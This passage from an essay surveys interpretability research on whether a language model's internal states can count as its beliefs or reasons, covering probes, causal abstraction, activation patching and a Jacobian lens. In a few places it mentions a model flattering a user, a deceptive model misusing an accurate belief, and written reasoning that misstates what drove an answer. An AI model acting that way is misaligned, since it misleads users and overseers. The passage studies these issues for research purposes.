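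He proposes a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to a certain square will win, the resulting goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log is impossible, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. The log could instead cover only active judgements or only the most important attitudes.

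A further proposal, "reason logging", bears directly on whether a state serves as a reason. The log would link an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the first plays a substantial role in forming the second. If the program also judged the queen move elegant but this judgement had no influence, the log would list it without a link. But a log that recorded only influence would wrongly list a belief as the reason Davidson's climber let go, when the belief caused him to let go only by unnerving him.

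Chalmers considers four existing methods that could contribute to a log. Causal tracing starts from a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris". Researchers corrupt the activations for the tower's name, which changes the answer, and then restore the original activations one place at a time to see which restorations bring "Paris" back. They can then edit the layer they find so that the model says the tower is in Rome and even advises people to fly there to see it. But the edited model may not answer "the Eiffel Tower" when asked for a tower in Rome. The method also handles only one fact at a time, which the researcher must choose in advance.

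Probes have a similar limitation, although combining them helps. In work from 2024 that Chalmers describes, one probe identifies people's names, another identifies countries, and a third determines which name goes with which country. Together they can recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose in advance what to look for. The largest one trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, but only about 100 were active at a time, so a researcher could log the active ones at every token. However, most of these units correspond at best to concepts rather than whole propositions, and some don't correspond even to concepts. If a unit is active when the model flatters a user, that doesn't necessarily mean the model is thinking about flattery.

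The fourth method is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This reasoning has the advantage of already being in sentences, but it often omits or misstates what led to the answer. Chalmers also points out that most of these methods deal with something like belief and have no obvious way to detect goals. A log that lists only beliefs would leave out the goals that an interpreter also uses to explain an action.

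#### Obstacles to a log

To turn activations into log entries, researchers need a theory of content. Chalmers notes that most theories appeal to the information a state carries, how the system uses the state, or both. Theories based on information work well for perception, where a cell may represent edges because edges activate it, but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Theories based on use handle those concepts better but often leave several interpretations open. Chalmers expects a successful theory to combine the two, and he accepts that nobody has a complete one.

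Content may also depend on things outside the network. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers, which looks and tastes like water, is a different chemical. He concluded that a person's thoughts about water and the thoughts of their double on that planet are about different substances, even if nothing in their heads differs. If he is right, a log must be based partly on facts about the environment. Chalmers suggests that a log could often use a description such as "the clear liquid around here" instead, which would usually explain behaviour just as well.

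A model may also give different answers to the same question when the wording changes. Chalmers compares this to people who are between believing something and not believing it. He sets aside whether AI systems have minds by using a notion of attitude so broad that even a thermostat has a goal. His later paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes the models that people interact with as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". This makes a log possible without a theory of mind, but it also lowers the standard, since a support link between two quasi-beliefs might show only that one state influenced another in a way that an interpreter finds intelligible.

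### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein start from the same tradition but look for beliefs inside the model. The usual ways of finding out what people believe work badly on language models. For example, we can offer a person a dollar if P is true or a dollar if Q is true, and see which bet they take, but a model can't receive the dollar and may have no interest in it. However, researchers can inspect and alter every activation in a model, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks claims as true or false, and set out four standards it should meet, each of which is a matter of degree.

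| Standard | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is usually right about claims that the model should know | States too unreliable to explain the model's success |
| Coherence | Its verdicts fit together across negation, combination and rewording | States that follow the wording of a sentence |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works on different subjects | A patchwork of separate markers for cities, numbers and so on |
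| Use | The model relies on it as it would on a belief | Information that only a probe exploits |

Accuracy alone is too weak a test because researchers can check it only on settled facts, where the true statements are also the ones that are easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a probe that seemed to detect whether a model believed a statement. The original data contained no negated statements. When they added some, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probe's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

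Researchers can check coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that is 30% confident that it is even should be 70% confident that it is odd. However, many states other than beliefs are coherent in this way, such as a state that tracks what is true in some fictional world.

Uniformity matters partly because it helps researchers. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracked truth differently for every subject would still have beliefs in some sense. But researchers could not use what they learned about its beliefs on geography to discover what it believed about a job applicant. Early results were discouraging, since the direction that marked truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

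The use standard is the closest to the question about reasons. Suppose a model recommends a $50 record player over a similar $75 one because the user wants to save money. If researchers push the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards "false", the model should recommend the $75 player and call it cheaper. Such examples are hard to turn into a general test because what a system does with a belief depends on its aims. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from an accurate belief about the prices, but they would tell the user different things.

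A recent test suggests that large models meet the standards reasonably well. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, report that such models are strongly sensitive to truth and that steering along the directions the probes found reliably changes their behaviour. Training the probes on diverse data produced directions that were consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate.

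Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that a state could meet all four standards without being a belief. People sometimes accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent while preparing the defence. What someone accepts also guides action and is fairly coherent. But belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across situations, whereas acceptance changes with what is at stake. Telling them apart would require varying the stakes and the evidence separately and watching what the model does. Probing alone would miss the difference, because the lawyer's representation of the client as innocent might look the same in the courtroom whether or not the lawyer believed it.

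Even a genuine belief need not be the reason for a given output. The woman who hoovered to annoy her neighbour also believed that she would be busy later. That belief would probably pass every test in the table, since she relies on it when she plans her day, but it was not why she hoovered. The standard of use requires only that a model tend to rely on a state, not that it did so on a particular occasion.

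### Neurons as reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, apply the language of reasons to single neurons. They treat a reason as a kind of force that pushes a thinker's beliefs towards some propositions and away from others. Their method uses a set W of possible situations, or "worlds", such as a set of images with their labels. A proposition A is the set of worlds in which it is true. A prior b gives each world a probability, and a reasons vector r lists the neuron's activation r(w) in each world w.

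The vector changes the prior by giving more weight to worlds in which the neuron is more active. The new probability of A is

b′(A) = Σ(w in A) e^r(w) b(w) / Σ(w in W) e^r(w) b(w)

The strength with which the neuron speaks for A is half the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds of A change:

D = ½ ln [ (b′(A) / b′(not A)) / (b(A) / b(not A)) ]

A neuron counts in favor of A if the number is positive and against A if it is negative. One neuron can count in favor of several propositions, which fits the fact that many neurons respond to more than one thing. To interpret a group of neurons, Hornischer and Leitgeb add their vectors.

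The credit network provides a small example. Let there be four worlds, one for each combination of high or low income and high or low rent, and give each a probability of ¼. The income unit h1 is 1 when income is high and −1 when it is low. The network recommends a high limit exactly when income is high, so A can stand for either. After the update, the odds of A are

(e + e) / (e⁻¹ + e⁻¹) = e² ≈ 7.39

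The prior odds were 1, so the strength is ½ ln e² = 1, and the probability of a high limit rises from 50% to 88%. The rent unit h2 has a strength of 0 for the same proposition, because high rent is equally common whether the limit is high or low.

The method has given the right answer so far only because the four worlds were equally likely. Suppose the prior instead reflects the original correlation of 0.9, so that the two worlds in which income and rent match have a probability of 0.475 each and the other two have 0.025 each. The rent unit still has no path to the output, but it now supports a high limit with a strength of 0.84, close to the income unit's 1. Choosing the worlds more carefully would fix this problem, but it wouldn't help with an idle duplicate. If another unit copied income and had no path to the output, its strength would be exactly 1 under either prior. Adding its vector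 to that of h1 would also double the strength to 2 and raise the probability to 98%, although a copy provides no new evidence.

Researchers can compute these strengths by running the network and recording its activations, without changing anything. This takes little compute, but the strength then depends only on the activations and on the chosen worlds and prior. Two units with the same activations have the same strength whatever the network does with them. The strength is therefore a refined form of covariation. It measures how much a neuron's activity would change the beliefs of an interpreter who updated by this rule.

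Hornischer and Leitgeb provide evidence of causal use separately, by intervening on the neurons that the strengths identify. In LeNet, a classic network for reading handwritten digits, they took images of a digit and roughly reversed and enlarged the activations of the 20 hidden neurons that counted most strongly against it. For nine of the ten digits, the network always stopped recognising the digit. Getting it to output a particular wrong digit was harder and worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten. They also altered ten positions in the last layer of a small Qwen model that was classifying film reviews. This flipped 97.9% of its correct "positive" answers and 98.6% of its correct "negative" ones.

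These results show that the strengths can help find neurons that matter, at least in later layers. They are less informative about how the networks normally work, because the changes were large and the last layer of the language model feeds straight into its answer. Training offers some further support, since LeNet withstood deliberately misleading noise better when the researchers trained it to give its output neurons stronger reasons for the correct digits. At the highest level of noise reported, its accuracy was 44.6%, against 27.1% for an ordinary copy. Stronger evidential links in the output layer seem useful, but that doesn't make the hidden neurons' activity the network's reasons.

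### Whether content is a researcher's gloss

The choice of worlds and propositions raises the more general worry that the content of a state may come partly from the researcher. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, defends a version of this claim about the brain. In David Marr's theory of vision, a filter takes the brightness at each point of the retinal image and calculates how quickly it changes. Its inputs and outputs stand for numbers, which Egan calls their mathematical content. The filter would compute the same function in a system for hearing. When vision scientists add that a state represents an edge, they ascribe what she calls cognitive content, which links the mathematics to the ability they want to explain.

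Egan calls this second kind of content a gloss. She imagines a visual mechanism whose states covary with edges on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an exact duplicate covary with shadows, which helps creatures there see what is around them. A textbook for both planets could say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. This would be just as correct but less helpful to readers on Earth. Whether a response counts as an error also depends on the task we are trying to explain. In dim light, the mechanism on Earth may respond to a shadow as it would to an edge. It still computes the same function, but we call the result a mistake because the mechanism has failed at that task.

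On Egan's account, the complete theory of the credit network would be the equation y = 2h1 together with facts about what h1 covaries with in the world. The statement "The network lends more because the applicant earns more" would be a useful way to present that theory to a lender, but it would not report a further fact about the network.

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's conditions for content to be more than a gloss and argues that some neuroscience meets them. Scientists must classify states partly by their content, so that a change of content would change the system itself. Something other than the scientists' convenience must also determine the content. Heemskerk's example is Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition in macaques. They described each face with 25 numbers for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture.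 Each cell in effect multiplies these numbers by its own sensitivities and adds the results. Some cells respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Heemskerk argues that since both kinds compute the same type of function, the researchers must be telling them apart by content.

The system's own ability to read a representation limits its content. Neuroscientists can often decode more from a cell than the rest of the brain can. Heemskerk imagines a neuron that fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, connected to cells that treat any rate above 50 as 50. A scientist with an electrode could tell the colours apart, but the system could not, so the difference is not part of what the neuron represents for the system. The cells that feed into a neuron also limit its content, because it can't represent anything they can't detect.

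Egan can reasonably answer that the two kinds of face cell have different numerical sensitivities, so a sufficiently detailed mathematical description would distinguish them. Heemskerk replies that the numbers look arbitrary until we know which features of a face they correspond to. That is true, but Egan's theory already includes facts about what states covary with, so it isn't clear that content adds anything. The evidence is also incomplete, because Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces from about 200 cells but only hypothesised that the brain reads the cells in the same way. Heemskerk himself treats the claim that the cells represent faces as a gloss, because the study defines "shape" precisely but leaves "face" as an everyday word.

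Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, thinks we can understand the role of talk of representation without first defining representation. Someone who found an unfamiliar computer on a beach would probably describe its circuits as representing 1s and 0s, because this makes it easier to model how the circuits affect one another. If Richmond is right, labels such as "income" and "rent" are worth using when they help researchers find a network's causal structure, whatever representation turns out to be. That would justify much of the language of interpretability research, but it would not show whether low income was the network's reason for rejecting an applicant.

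The three positions disagree less about the credit network than one might expect. On Heemskerk's account, h2 has no content for the system because nothing later in the network uses it, and h1 represents income because income is the only input that reaches it. Egan also holds that covariation is not enough, and that a state has cognitive content only if the system uses it in a way that helps with the task. So even if content is a gloss, a researcher can't correctly describe h2, the idle rent unit, as the reason for a credit limit. Egan leaves the researcher to choose how to describe h1, for example as "income", "ability to repay" or "the first number on the form", though only some of those descriptions make the recommended limit look reasonable.

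## Whether an intervention shows what a state represents

Raising h1 raises the credit limit by the same amount whether we call h1 "income", "ability to repay" or "the first number on the form". The experiment shows that h1 affects the credit limit, but not which label is correct. Researchers who want to know what a state represents therefore usually use a more demanding test. They write down an algorithm that the network might be following, change a step in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and check whether the two outputs still agree.

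### Causal abstraction

The theory behind this method is causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* defines it with two translations. One, τ, turns states of the network L into states of the algorithm H, and the other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention i,

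τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

We get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it.

The usual test is an interchange intervention, a kind of activation patching that sets a state to the value it would have had on a different input. Suppose a lender sets a household's credit limit by adding two salaries and subtracting the rent. Household A has salaries of 3 and 1 and a rent of 2, so its limit is 2. Household B has salaries of 6 and 2 and a rent of 3, so its limit is 5. A network that gets these right could be following either of two algorithms:

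- Add the salaries to get a total T, then subtract the rent.
- Subtract the rent from the first salary to get a remainder U, then add the second salary.

The algorithms give the same output for every household, so ordinary testing can't distinguish them. But copying T from B's run into A's gives 8 − 2 = 6, whereas copying U gives 3 + 1 = 4. If copying a state of the network from B's run into A's changes A's limit from 2 to 6, that is evidence for the first algorithm. Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs, and the interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of outputs that match the algorithm's.

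Even a perfect score doesn't fully settle what T represents. The same swaps would give the same numbers if the inputs were two deposits and a withdrawal, and T would then be the total paid into an account. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* deals with this by assuming that the inputs and outputs already have contents, and argues that a state's place in the algorithm can then settle what the state represents, at least in some cases. This is plausible for T, but less helpful when the content of the inputs is in dispute, as it is for language models.

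### Erasing one feature and damaging another

A swap replaces a state with one that the network could have produced by itself. Erasing a feature by projection may leave a state that the network could not have produced, and Harding objects that this method does not protect information about other properties.

The original credit network shows how much damage this can do. Its output is 2h1, where h1 is income, and the idle unit h2 is rent. A researcher who wants to erase rent might compare the average activations of high-rent and low-rent applicants and remove the direction that separates them. Because income and rent correlate at 0.9, the two groups differ in income by 0.9 times as much as they differ in rent, so the direction is (0.9, 1). Removing it changes the output from 2x1 to roughly

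y = 1.10x1 − 0.99x2

After the researcher tries to erase rent, someone whose income and rent are both one standard deviation above average gets a limit of 0.11 instead of 2. Rent had no influence before this attempt, but the drop makes it look as if the network relied heavily on it.

Removing random directions for comparison can rule out some of these mistakes. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on both text and images. They found the direction that separates a model's average representation of text from its average representation of images, and removed it while the model worked on text-only problems. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy fell by 27.6 percentage points on following navigation instructions through a described space, but rose by 5.6 points on evaluating logical expressions. None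 of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. A random direction might do less harm because it removes less of the activation, so they also tested directions that removed a matching amount. With these, the gap between the two kinds of task averaged −1.9 points, compared with 15.2 for the text-image direction.

These controls make general damage an unlikely explanation, but they don't show what the direction represents. Zhang and colleagues call the structure "vision-shaped" but don't claim that the model forms anything like a picture. They also avoid the word "spatial", because in a 32-billion-parameter model the effect extended to visual attributes unrelated to space. In two other models, which process images separately for understanding and generation, removing the direction for understanding harmed performance broadly. That direction overlapped with some of the largest components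 of the activations, so erasing it raised the problem Harding describes.

### A swap that opens a dormant pathway

Swaps can mislead too, if researchers replace only the part of a state that lies along one direction v. If the activations h_A and h_B from two inputs extend p_A and p_B along v, the second activation becomes

h′ = h_B + (p_A − p_B)v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that intervening on a subspace can produce exactly the expected change through a pathway the network does not normally use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units, h1, h2 and h3, have values (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h2 + h3, so the signal passes through h3. h1 varies with the input but has no path to the output, while h2 has a path but is dormant because its value is always 0.

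Suppose the network is running on the input 1 and we swap in values from a run on the input 5. Swapping h1 alone doesn't change the output, because h1 isn't connected to it, and neither does swapping h2 alone, because h2 is 0 in both runs. But if we swap along the direction halfway between h1 and h2, the difference in h1 also changes h2. The hidden units go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped h3. A researcher who saw only the output could easily conclude that the halfway direction carries the input through the network.

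Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go somewhere together and John then gives something to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". They used gradient descent to find a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode which name came first. Swapping along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, which is odd, because swapping the layer's entire state slightly increased that preference. They then removed the part of the direction that couldn't affect the layer's output, which should have made no difference if the rest was doing the work. The effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream did much better on a similar check, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. (Anything over 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name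 on average.)

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition. It attributes the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how they trained and evaluated their directions. The copying network gives the reply some support. If we rotate the axes of its hidden layer, the halfway direction takes over the role of h3, and the other two axes become the idle and dormant ones. Makelov and colleagues point this out, but answer that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components. That seems a fair answer for GPT-2, where the direction outperformed the whole layer that contained it. But it means a researcher can't identify an illusion from the swap alone, and has to know something about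 how the network is built.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Networks rarely store each variable of an algorithm in its own set of neurons, so before swapping anything, researchers train a map φ that redescribes a layer's activations. They swap part of the redescribed state and convert the result back into activations with the inverse of φ. Most studies allow only rotations or similar linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be linear.

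Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the method is uninformative without such a limit, because if φ can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, and that every layer has some state that would produce each output. Roughly, a hidden state that still identifies the input contains enough information for a sufficiently powerful map to work out the algorithm's variables. The map can then pick a hidden state that leads to the required answer, so the map may be implementing the algorithm even if the network does not.

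Their experiments suggest that swaps can succeed even if the network can't perform the task. In one experiment, a small network received four objects and determined whether the first two and the last two were both matching pairs or both mismatched pairs. With linear maps, the accuracy of the swaps dropped sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored the results of its comparisons. The drop disappeared with non-linear maps. With the most complex map, the swaps were also over 80% accurate on a network with random weights.

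In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences much like those about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names and uses it to choose one. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model started getting the answers right only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the largest map fitted the algorithm to it almost perfectly throughout training. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own.

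The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists. For one algorithm in the four-object task, accuracy stayed near 50% whichever kind of map the researchers trained. A map they trained for the Pythia models also failed on names that were not in its training data. This suggests that the map did not capture how the model keeps track of names, since a map that did should work for "Priya" as well as for "Juana".

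### Limits on the map and tests on new inputs

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps, since later layers can easily read information in a linear form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. But small recurrent networks store sequences non-linearly, so a strict limit could miss real representations. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results appealing because they followed the model's progress so closely, but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that even a linear map may learn part of the task. The misleading directions in GPT-2 were also linear.

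Running the same search on an untrained network is an easy additional check. If the search does just as well there, its success on the trained network is no evidence that training produced the algorithm.

Tests on new inputs are more promising, partly because they also provide evidence about what a state represents. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a hypothetical child who can judge whether two shapes match if and only if two faces have the same expression. If the child has a general state for "same", and can tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the state represented at most "same" within a limited range of things. The paper reports that a similar approach helps predict how language models behave. Researchers used linear maps to locate the variables a model uses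 to judge whether a price lies between two others, and those variables helped predict its behaviour when the prices were in an unfamiliar currency.

The paper presents Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger version of an old argument, associated with Hilary Putnam and John Searle, that almost any physical system carries out any computation if computation is defined loosely enough. Surprisingly, it doesn't treat the result as much of a problem. If we want to explain only one precisely defined behaviour, it argues, even a contrived map shows us how to control that behaviour, and it is hard to see what more we could ask for. We need a stricter standard if we also want to predict what the system will do next. I expect most people who ask for a system's reasons want the stricter standard, because a reason for one decision should bear on similar decisions too.

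### Many explanations of one behaviour

Simple maps don't guarantee a single answer either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network small enough that they could check its possible explanations one by one (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on.

One study first searched a network for circuits, meaning parts that reproduce the network's behaviour on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. It then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as "both inputs are on", and kept every interpretation that fitted the activations. The circuits averaged 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The study also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for places in the network where swapping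 activations would have the effect the algorithm predicted. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Median interpretations of circuits | Median matches for algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network in the study had exactly one interpretation of its circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match for an algorithm. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks. Some of the variety is harmless, since a circuit with an unnecessary neuron counts separately from the same circuit without it. Disagreements about content are more serious. For example, "exclusive or" can be computed as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". A neuron that stands for "both are on" in the first algorithm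 has no counterpart in the second.

We can't safely assume that large language models have the same problem to the same degree. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, and they reasonably ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears with scale to show why.

#### Whether there has to be one right explanation

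Williams and colleagues would question why we expected a single explanation. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating only one of them as the real mechanism. Similarly, the best way to divide up a network may depend on whether we want to control it, predict it or detect deception. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously. They read Wu and colleagues' reply about illusions as arguing partly that the disputed directions are useful because they still let researchers predict and control the model.

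However, descriptions of organs and cells are compatible because they are at different levels. Méloux and colleagues held both the behaviour and the level of description fixed, and still found explanations that contradict one another. A rejected applicant who asks whether the model compared their income with their rent won't be satisfied to hear that the answer depends on which of two perfect explanations is used.

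Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the opposite view, that each network has a single underlying explanation for researchers to find. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, which excludes explanations that match only the outputs. But the rival explanations of "exclusive or" also fit the activations inside the network, so this standard would need a stricter notion of matching to choose between them.

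#### When two explanations are the same

Some explanations that seem to compete might be the same explanation in different words. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they estimate equivalence. To compare two models, they make variants of each by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour. They then check whether a variant's activations are more similar to those of its own original than to those of the other model. The score is near 0 if the variants are always more similar to their own originals, and near 1 if the comparison can't distinguish the two models.

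They tried this on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six methods by hand, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Pairs of models that used the same method scored high. Pairs that used different sorting methods averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting model and one counting model averaged 0.01. On the task with two names, pairs averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier studies of their circuits.

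This could save a lot of work, because a researcher could study a small model and apply the findings to a large one that scores as equivalent. But it can't settle what a state represents, because on this definition the same networks implement the algorithm whether we label T "total salaries" or "total deposits".

### The city and the word

Suppose a language model is answering a question about the capital of Poland, and researchers insert a state from a question about the capital of France. The answer changes from "Warsaw" to "Paris". This would happen whether the state represents the city of Paris or the word "Paris". The difference matters if the state is to serve as a reason, because the fact that Paris is the capital of France supports the answer as a claim about geography, while the fact that people usually write "Paris" after "the capital of France is" supports it as a guess about the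 next word.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a model trained only on text cannot connect words to the things they refer to. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut and cannot connect the signal to one.

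Williams argues that such a model could represent the city after all, if the relations among its states mirror relations in the world. As with the rat's place cells, the system must also exploit this correspondence, since distances between states in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids by chance. To exploit it, the system's processing must be sensitive to the relations among its states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the ones in the world.

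Interventions can test for sensitivity. Williams describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers extracted the vector that a model added to get from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other cases took the model from "China" to "Beijing" and from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", although it had no effect 37% of the time. So the model seems to use a relation between its states. But the words "China" and "Beijing" are related, as the places are, because they appear together in text, and the experiment doesn't show which relation the model is exploiting.

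To find out what a state represents, we have to ask what would count as success for the model. Imagine that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong about the geography but has correctly predicted what most people would write. For Williams, which standard applies depends on the model's training. The standard is predicting text after pre-training alone, and possibly truth after fine-tuning on human ratings. Even then, the standard doesn't settle what a particular state represents, because a model that only predicts text might imitate someone who is bad at geography by first representing the true capital and then avoiding it.

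Williams therefore proposes an experiment to distinguish the two contents. Writers may well mention Australia more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with its capital, Abuja. Researchers could adjust a model's states to match the real capitals more closely, then to match the word patterns more closely, and see which change improves its performance more. A 2023 experiment did about half of this. When researchers pushed two models' states for city names away from the cities' true coordinates, the models became worse at naming each city's country. However, the researchers didn't try the corresponding change for word patterns. They also graded the answers on truth, although both models had been trained only to predict text.

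The full experiment would be much better evidence than a swap, because it would separate two contents that nearly always go together. But it would still depend on the link between content and success. *Representation in large language models* rejects that link, arguing that even a mostly inaccurate representation can support reliable success at a particular task. For example, a model with the wrong capital for most countries could do very well in a quiz on European capitals. Correcting its African and Asian capitals wouldn't improve its score, but that would hardly show that its states for those capitals were about words.

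## Whether any internal state works as a premise

Knowing what a state represents would not tell us how widely the model can use it. A person who learns that an animal is a spider can conclude that it has eight legs, that it isn't an insect and that it probably eats flies. The same premise supports all these conclusions and others the person has never considered. The income unit in the credit network, by contrast, can only raise or lower one number. If language models have anything like premises, they should have states whose contents many different later computations can use.

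The best evidence that some internal states work as premises comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. In it, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues argue that a small part of a model's activations holds concepts that the model can put into words, reason with and apply to new tasks, while most of its processing goes on elsewhere. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some used the smaller Haiku 4.5 or the larger Opus 4.5. At Anthropic's invitation, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues responded in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One contributor, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, tried with two co-workers to repeat some of the experiments on an open model.

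### The Jacobian lens

The study's main tool finds directions in activation space that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later on. Suppose we make a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at position t and at every later position. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes this effect to a first approximation, by giving the rate at which each entry of the final vector changes with each entry of the earlier one. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 passages of text:

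J(ℓ) = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ]

where E is the average over passages, over positions t and over all positions t′ from t onwards. The lens then reads an activation h at layer ℓ by computing

lens(h) = softmax( W norm( J(ℓ) h ) )

where norm is a rescaling step, W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the tokens that the activation tends, on average, to make the model say. Each token also has its own direction at each layer, called its lens vector, which is the matching row of W J(ℓ).

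A probe for "spider" would need labelled examples, and someone would have to think of looking for "spider" first. The lens covers the whole vocabulary without labels. It is also based on effects instead of correlations, because pushing an activation along the "spider" vector makes the model more likely to say "spider". But this holds only on average across ordinary text, so finding "spider" in a particular activation doesn't show that the model is using it there.

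The researchers average across passages because a state may promote a word in one passage for reasons specific to that passage. But a direction that raises a word's score by 0.3 in each of ten passages has the same average effect as one that raises it by 3 in a single passage and has no effect in the other nine, though only the first is widely available. Medians would separate the two, and the researchers found that lenses built from medians performed about as well as those built from averages.

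The Jacobian lens is surprisingly bad at predicting what the model will say next. An older tool, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's output from the activations at each layer, and does better at every depth. But the tuned lens tends to show the final answer where the Jacobian lens shows an intermediate step. Here too, predicting the output better did not mean identifying what the model uses better. On questions that need an intermediate step, erasing the Jacobian lens's vector for that step changed the output about twice as much as erasing the tuned lens's vector.

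### The J-space and the coordinate swap

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so some combination of lens vectors will match almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that can be built by adding positive amounts of a limited number of lens vectors, usually no more than 25. The part of an activation inside the J-space is the closest such sum, and the part outside is the remainder. The inside part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

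The lens produces little that makes sense in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mostly gives the next token. The researchers think the J-space operates in the layers in between.

To replace one concept with another, they use a coordinate swap. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors for the old concept and the new one. The amounts of each in an activation h are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which allows for any overlap between the two vectors. The swap exchanges these amounts:

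h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ reverses the order of the two entries of c. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap removes 2.5 units of the "spider" vector and adds 2.5 of the "ant" vector. Everything at right angles to both vectors stays as it was. Unlike an interchange intervention, the swap doesn't copy a state from another run, so it can leave the model in a state that it would not have reached by itself.

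### Two-step questions

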